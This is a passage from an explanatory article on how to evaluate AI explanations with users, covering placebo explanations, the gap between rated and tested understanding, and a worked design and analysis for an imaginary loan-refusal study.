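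The ratings differed much less between real and placebo explanations than test error did. The table gives these differences, measured in standard deviations. The difference for test error was calculated from the published averages and test statistic.

| Measure | Advantage of real over placebo explanations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the test | about 0.60 |
| Rating of how much the explanations helped | 0.30 |
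| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.23 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.04 |

None of the differences in ratings was significant, but with 63 people per group, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.30. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point or more on the seven-point scale only for satisfaction with the agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users liked both agents equally, but weaker evidence that they found both kinds of explanation equally helpful.

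Individuals who were more satisfied with the practice section did tend to make smaller errors, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.32 for ratings of how much the explanations helped and 0.07 for satisfaction with the agent. With a correlation of 0.39, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people would also be the more accurate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this may overstate how well the ratings reflect understanding, because participants saw their errors and bonuses after every test case and gave their ratings at the end. Some may have rated the practice section highly because they knew they had done well.

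The same researchers had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. A real explanation gave a reason for a move, for example that it attacked the king and rook at once, while a placebo described it as "the most advantageous". People who had read real explanations did better on later puzzles than those who had read placebos, but again not significantly better than those who had read no explanations. Ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. The scores come from 70 people and the ratings from 96, so the participants are not quite the same for both measures.

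Placebo explanations can also affect trust. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from a 1970s experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies".

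Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. The app gave real explanations for its requests and recommendations, placebo explanations or none. One placebo explanation was that the app needed users' details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real ones. Placebos and real explanations had the same median on six of the eight statements the researchers compared.

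The app also recommended a salad, although the instructions said the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Ratings and behaviour therefore agreed, but the groups were very small and the study did not test what participants knew about the app.

Placebo explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

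### Ratings before and after people see their results

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Laypeople rated their understanding lower after they had to explain how something worked or apply what they knew. The illusion was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or film plots. One suggested cause is that people mistake being able to name the parts of something for knowing how the parts work together.

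SHAP charts might encourage the same mistake, because they score each feature but do not show how the features interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests that showed a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, with red and blue shading for each feature's SHAP score. They could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 worked alone online.

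Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Average rating | On a video call | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

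People lowered their ratings after seeing the test results, but not after just taking the test. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only on the video calls, where people spent longer on it (10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 online). An evaluator who wants a quiz to make ratings more realistic therefore has to show people the answers too.

Participants had learned only a little. They answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on the video calls and 2.66 online, when guessing would give about 1.9. The final ratings may not be accurate either. The online group rated their understanding lower at the end than before they saw any explanations, although they presumably knew no less. Disappointment may have caused some of the drop. A comparison group that rated itself just as often without seeing any results would have helped separate the effect of the results from that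 of repeated questioning.

### A preference that reversed between two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested the same two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task. In both, participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw each kind for 12 meals. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its errors included mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

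In the prediction task, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
| Trust, out of five | 3.55 | 3.40 |
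| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Trust, out of five | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations that showed similar meals when they had to predict the AI's answer, but preferred explanations that listed ingredients when they had to decide for themselves. A designer who relied on preferences from the prediction task would have chosen the explanation that people liked less in the more realistic decision task. In the decision task, people caught fewer of the AI's errors with the ingredient explanations, even though they preferred them.

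The figures in the table imply that overall accuracy was nearly equal, however, at about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients, because the AI was usually right. The explanation people rated higher was therefore the worse one only if catching the AI's errors matters more than overall accuracy, as it may in lending or medicine. Each person judged only three errors with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and found the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance.

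The prediction test was weak. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI was always right, but on average they scored 64%. The identical scores for the two explanations may therefore reflect a confusing task more than equal understanding.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal has to do with mental effort. The prediction task made people study the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding (2.94 out of 5, compared with 2.79). In the decision task, they could skim a list and accept the AI's answer, and the list may have made the AI look competent. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

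They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals and ten found them easier to understand, so their opinions resembled those of people in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay closer attention. But if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Students in a laboratory may also differ from online workers in other ways. Many said that the similar meals made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted wrong recommendations more often when shown those meals, which was the opposite of the online result.

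### When the test misses something too

Scores on a test of understanding can also predict people's decisions poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same features of each apartment, and the predictions were the same for all but one test apartment.

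In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They also rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. But they did not follow its predictions more closely or estimate prices more accurately. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, the difference in confidence was not significant, but the other results held.

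The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the model's formula corrected this error less than people who did not. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

An explanation can also produce high test scores while hiding what matters most. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then wrote simpler sets of rules that reproduced at least 97% of the model's outputs. This was possible even without mentioning race or gender, because other features carry much of the same information. Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one set of rules:

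| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to use it |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| Rules that mention race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| Rules that mention none of these | 70% |
| Rules that mention only criminal history | 88% |

Criminal history here means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had named as the most relevant features. With only about ten people per group, the percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be an accident. The students reacted sensibly to what they read, but they could not know what the rules left out.

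Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust, but a forward simulation test might not have exposed the problem either, because a student who memorized the most misleading rules could have predicted about 98% of the model's outputs. An evaluator would need to ask a counterfactual question, such as what the model would predict if only the defendant's race were different.

### Studies in which ratings and scores agreed

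Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found the same pattern in ratings and in tested understanding. They showed 271 people a system that recommends a restaurant to a group of five, one of whom has different tastes. For some participants it chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, for others the one with the highest minimum rating, and for others the one with the most ratings above three. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or that sentence with a bar chart.

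In the test, participants predicted a recommendation, chose a change that would alter it, and judged whether a recommendation was correct, with two questions of each type. Before and after the test, they rated the statements "I understand how the model works to predict the best recommendation for the group" and "I can predict how the model will behave".

The rule for choosing restaurants affected both the test scores and the ratings, but the explanations affected neither. An evaluator with only the ratings would have reached the same conclusion about whether the explanations helped as one with the test scores. One reason may be that participants rated statements about the abilities being tested, rather than about enjoyment or trust. However, this agreement is between group averages, and does not show that the people who gave high ratings also had high scores.

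Ratings also tend to fall when an explanation is visibly poor. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed users down and made them less satisfied. Papenmeier, in a thesis at the University of Twente, found that nonsensical explanations can lower trust and that good ones did not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their behaviour.

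### Why the two come apart

Part of the gap arises because many rating statements are not about understanding. "I enjoyed the AI agent", one of the statements in the Social Security experiment, has no obvious connection with choosing the right pension age. In that experiment, ratings of preparation for the test or of insights for future cases were more closely related to accuracy. But better wording cannot close the whole gap, because when Chromik and colleagues asked directly about understanding, people still lowered their ratings once they saw their results.

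Short tests are another cause, because luck affects the scores. A measure's reliability, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Unreliable measures weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the rating and 0.4 for the test, the observed correlation will be about 0.34. A correlation this low may therefore understate the true one. Evaluators can estimate a test's reliability by comparing people's scores on one half of the questions with their scores on the other half.

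Unreliability cannot explain all of these results, though, because it does not reverse a preference or lower a whole group's average. Its effect is also too small to explain the pension experiment. If real explanations truly raised satisfaction with the agent by 0.60 standard deviations, a rating with a reliability of 0.5 would still show a difference of about 0.42, but the observed difference was 0.04.

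A narrow range of scores or of explanation quality can also weaken the relationship between ratings and tested understanding. In Baer and colleagues' study, nearly all participants with the least correct heatmaps scored close to chance, which may be why their ratings were mostly unrelated to their accuracy. Similarly, if a lender compares ten polished letters of about equal quality, the ratings will probably depend mostly on style. But a narrow range does not explain the results of the placebo experiments, which compared an explanation containing useful information with one containing none.

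Those results would make more sense if users often could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. People in the placebo groups never saw a real explanation to compare theirs with, and the placebos were fluent and relevant. Users can notice nonsense or excessive length, but if they cannot inspect the model, they cannot notice a missing feature or a false claim about it. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that people can judge their understanding better after feedback. An evaluator could test the effect of feedback by showing a randomly chosen half of the participants their scores before everyone rates the explanation. If ratings and scores are no more strongly correlated in that half, lack of feedback is not the main problem.

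### Reasons to keep ratings

Ratings are still worth collecting, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using them alongside measures of performance. In their study, ratings of mental demand suggested why people might skim a list of ingredients, which accuracy scores alone would not have done.

Researchers also need ratings of understanding to detect overconfidence. Suppose two refused loan applicants both wrongly believe that not having a checking account counted against them. One is unsure and phones the lender. The other is certain, opens an account and applies again, which lowers his chances. Both would get the same score on a quiz, but the explanation has harmed the second applicant more.

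An evaluator can measure overconfidence by asking people how sure they are of each answer, as a percentage. Someone who is 80% sure on average and gets six of ten questions right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chromik and colleagues asked for confidence after each prediction, though on a five-point scale. People who worked alone online were more confident than those on video calls, but their predictions were further from the right answers. If an explanation raises confidence but not accuracy, researchers who record only accuracy will conclude that it made no difference.

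## One evaluation from plan to report

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a counterfactual explanation helps loan applicants understand a refusal. The study below and its numbers are imaginary, except for numbers credited to a source.

### The claim and the test

The evaluator first writes down a claim that the results could contradict. Here, the claim is that people who applied for a loan in the past two years predict this lender's decisions on new applications more accurately after reading refusal letters with a counterfactual than after reading the same letters without one.

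The primary measure is the share of 20 new decisions that a participant predicts correctly. The smallest difference that matters is 10 percentage points, or two more correct predictions, because the lender would not rewrite its letters for a smaller gain. The evaluator preregisters all this and recruits 85 people for each of three groups. One group's letters contain the decision alone, another's add a counterfactual, and the third's add a placebo sentence. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, groups of this size give a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

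The true gain may well be smaller. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports the drink-driving experiment that Kenny and colleagues later repeated with language models. Counterfactuals raised people's accuracy by only 4.6 points compared with stating an app's decisions without explaining them. If the lender would value a gain that small, it needs about 400 people per group or a longer test. Participants in the 2022 experiment made 80 predictions each, which is probably one reason their scores had a standard deviation of only 8 points.

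The test cases should check the conclusions that applicants are likely to draw. Someone who reads that the model would have approved a 24-month loan may assume that it would also have approved an 18-month loan, or that a shorter loan would work for anyone in similar circumstances. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that such intuitive readings can be wrong for complex models. The evaluator chooses six cases that go further than a counterfactual in one of the letters, six applicants who resemble someone in the letters, and eight other applications from the lender's files. The model approves half of each set.

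### The session, minute by minute

| Minute | What participants do | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Give consent, read the instructions and answer a question about them | People who misread the task leave before they join a group |
| 3–10 | Read ten applications with the model's decisions, including five refusal letters | Every group sees the same cases |
| 10–11 | Rate how well they understand how the lender decides | The rating records the impression the letters made, before the test can change it |
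| 11–20 | Predict 20 new decisions without feedback | No question about the quality of the letters has yet drawn attention to them |
| 20–21 | Give the same rating again | Only the test separates the two ratings |
| 21–26 | Choose a plan for each of four refused applicants | This extra practice cannot affect the ratings or the test |
| 26–29 | Fill in a satisfaction scale | Its statements cannot influence the other measures |
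| 29–30 | Comment on the study and see their test score | Feedback can no longer change any answer |

Participants can look back at the ten letters during the test, as real applicants could. In the planning task, each refused applicant has a letter and a limit on monthly payments that rules out the change in the counterfactual. Participants choose one of four affordable plans for a new application, and the evaluator has already checked that the model would approve exactly one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a similar task, in which 41 participants chose between suggested changes in realistic credit scenarios over two days.

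For the rating, the evaluator can adapt a five-step scale from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which runs from "Not at all" to "Very well" and includes "Good, but I might have missed something". The original question is about a single credit decision, so the evaluator has to change it to cover how the lender makes decisions, which is what the test covers.

A repeated rating can be misleading if people change their standards. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said in their own words that it had improved. They judged themselves more strictly the second time because they had discovered how much there was to know. The evaluator can also ask participants how much of the relevant information they think they have seen.

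Asking about satisfaction last also has a drawback, because a hard test may put people in a bad mood. The evaluator should report the result as satisfaction after a test, and could ask a random half of the participants before the test instead to see whether the order matters.

Over the next two days, the evaluator interviews the six highest and six lowest scorers in the counterfactual group by video call. Each person explains how they reached some of their predictions and then predicts a new case. Their accounts may suggest what the letters failed to convey.

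The plan omits eye tracking because the claim is about what applicants learn, which gaze data would not show. Eye tracking would be useful if the test found no benefit and the lender wanted to know whether low scorers had read the counterfactual. A small laboratory study could check this, with the counterfactual placed well apart from the rest of the letter.

### Four patterns in the results

The table shows one set of results for the group without explanations and four possible sets for the counterfactual group. All the figures are invented.

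| | Understanding, rated before the test (1–5) | New decisions predicted correctly | Plans the model would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 3.1 | 58% | 45% |
| **Counterfactual** | | | |
| Ratings up, test flat | 3.8 | 59% | 46% |
| Test up, ratings flat | 3.1 | 70% | 57% |
| Test up, decisions unchanged | 3.6 | 70% | 46% |
| Average gain from a minority | 3.4 | 70% | 52% |

With 85 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference in test scores extends about 6 points either side. The interval for the plans extends about 9 points either side, because each person chooses only four plans.

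If ratings rise and test scores stay flat, the lender can claim that the counterfactual makes applicants feel better informed. The 1-point difference in test scores has an interval from −5 to 7, which rules out the 10-point gain the lender was looking for. The next step is to check the placebo group's ratings. If they rose just as much, any extra sentence would probably have had the same effect.

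If test scores rise and ratings stay flat, the lender can claim that the counterfactual helps people predict its decisions. The interval for the 12-point gain runs from 6 to 18, so the true gain could be below 10. Flat ratings are no reason to withhold an explanation that teaches people something, but applicants who don't realise what they have learned may not act on it. The interviewer can ask high scorers why they rated themselves so low.

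Both patterns occur in Warren and colleagues' experiment, depending on the comparison. The counterfactual group was more accurate than people who saw only the app's decisions, but not significantly more satisfied. The group was clearly more satisfied than people who read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units" (27.8 points out of 40, compared with 22.8), but not significantly more accurate. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes earlier studies of counterfactuals that also found one pattern or the other. A report that counterfactuals "improved satisfaction but not understanding" should therefore identify the comparison group.

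If test scores rise but decisions show no clear change, the lender may claim better predictions but not more successful applications. It also cannot rule out an effect on decisions, since the interval for the plans runs from −8 to 10 points. To find the cause, the evaluator can ask participants what the model would do with the plan they chose. Those who wrongly expect an approval have not learned enough about the model, while those who correctly expect a refusal chose the plan for another reason, perhaps because it was cheaper. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* proposes that people consider both the size of a change and whether it is acceptable to them.

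A minority of participants can also produce an average gain. Suppose 25 of the 85 people in the counterfactual group average 94% and the other 60 average 60%. The group's average is 70%, but those 60 people averaged only 2 points more than people without explanations. The lender may report the average gain, but should add that the letter made little difference for most readers.

Dividing people by their own scores always produces a high group and a low one, so the split alone proves nothing. A distinct cluster of high scorers that is missing from the group without explanations would be better evidence. A plot with one dot per person, like the one Baer and colleagues published, would reveal such a cluster, which a bar chart of the two averages would hide. The next step is to find out from the interviews what the high scorers noticed, rewrite the letter to point it out, and test the new version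 on other people.

### One main result or several

An evaluator who names a single primary measure can use the whole 5% risk of a false positive on one test. With five main tests, evaluators commonly divide the risk as a precaution and require a p-value below 0.01 for each. The imaginary study would then need 120 people per group instead of 85.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* shows why the threshold matters. Cau and Spano gave 288 people loan applications to approve or reject, and set the threshold at 0.01 because they had five such hypotheses. The p-value for the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was 0.0149. They acknowledge in a footnote that this missed the threshold, but write in the abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy", which the result does not support. Also, the hypothesis was about feature-based explanations,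 so the result for counterfactuals is something to test in another study.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) does not correct for multiple comparisons because it has only three main analyses for each question, covering accuracy, response time and confidence. That is acceptable if readers see all three results and each answers a different question, but not if a significant result on any one of them would count as success.

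### Twenty answers from each person

In the test, 85 people give 1,700 answers per group, but the answers are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the letters will make the same mistake repeatedly. Ignoring this would make the interval for the 12-point gain about 3 points either side instead of 6.

Averaging each person's answers solves that problem but doesn't account for the fact that answers to the same case also resemble one another, as *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer* explains for an experiment in which 398 people judged the same 20 food products. If the counterfactual helps a lot with some applications and not at all with others, the result depends on which 20 applications the evaluator chose. *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022) reports that, in simulations where effects varied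 widely between items, analyses of averaged answers often found effects that did not exist.

A mixed-effects model accounts for both people and cases. For the loan study it could be:

log-odds of a correct prediction = a + b × G + person + case + s × G

G is 1 for the counterfactual group and 0 for the group without explanations, so b is the average effect of the counterfactual. The person term is higher for people who are good at the task, and the case term is higher for easy applications. The last term, s, allows the counterfactual to help more with some applications than with others. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) recommends models with terms for both people and items because they control false positives best. Cau and Spano's model had a term for each person but none for each loan application, so their results are less certain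 to hold for other applications.

The model's output is an odds ratio, which the evaluator should convert into percentage points. A rise from 58% to 70% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, but the same ratio would take a group from 85% to only about 91%.

Hase and Bansal used a bootstrap instead. In the loan study, a program would randomly draw 85 people from each group and 20 cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the groups. It would repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences would form the interval.

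### What to report

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Many left out details that a reader would need to judge or repeat the study. The gaps suggest a short checklist:

| Item | Gap in the 42 papers | What the loan study would report |
|---|---|---|
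| Interface | 21 described the study's screens only in words | Screenshots of every page for each group |
| Location | Unclear in 29 | Online, on participants' own devices, with country and dates |
| Pay | Not discussed in 38 | £6 for 30 minutes, plus 10p per correct prediction |
| Exact questions | Some asked nearly the same thing several times | Full wording, order, answer options and scoring key |
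| Significance tests | None in 29 | The difference, its 95% interval and the exact model |

None of the 42 studies was preregistered, and 16 tested an explanation without comparing it with anything. Cau and Spano's paper shows that fuller reporting is practical. It reports participants' pay (£2.70 for an average of 18 minutes, plus 12p per correct decision), the attention checks and the wording of the questions.

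Babakov and colleagues argue that the lack of significance tests has made the field too optimistic. Their counts are weak evidence for this, since 15 of the 28 papers without a test reported a positive effect, compared with 6 of the 13 with one. Adding tests would not fix most of these studies, because 25 of them had ten participants or fewer, so a test would detect only very large effects.

Published guidelines overlap with this checklist but differ in emphasis. Rong and colleagues also ask for details of recruitment, payment, the exact conditions and the variant of each statistical test, but their reporting list does not include location or screenshots. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) is more useful for planning. It describes a sequence in which evaluators decide on the objective and target group, then the measures, then the participants and procedure.

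*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks for papers on explainability: a clear definition, claims that evidence could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real use, and evaluation with users in the intended setting. The test of faithfulness is an important addition to the table and is simple to run in the loan study. The evaluator makes the change named in each counterfactual, runs the application through the model again and checks whether the model approves it.

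Both Rong and colleagues and Babakov and colleagues allow researchers to combine self-rated and tested understanding into a single score if the two agree well enough. Even then, the loan study should report them separately. If the counterfactual raised only one, a combined score would show a moderate improvement in "understanding", and the lender could not tell whether its applicants had learned anything.
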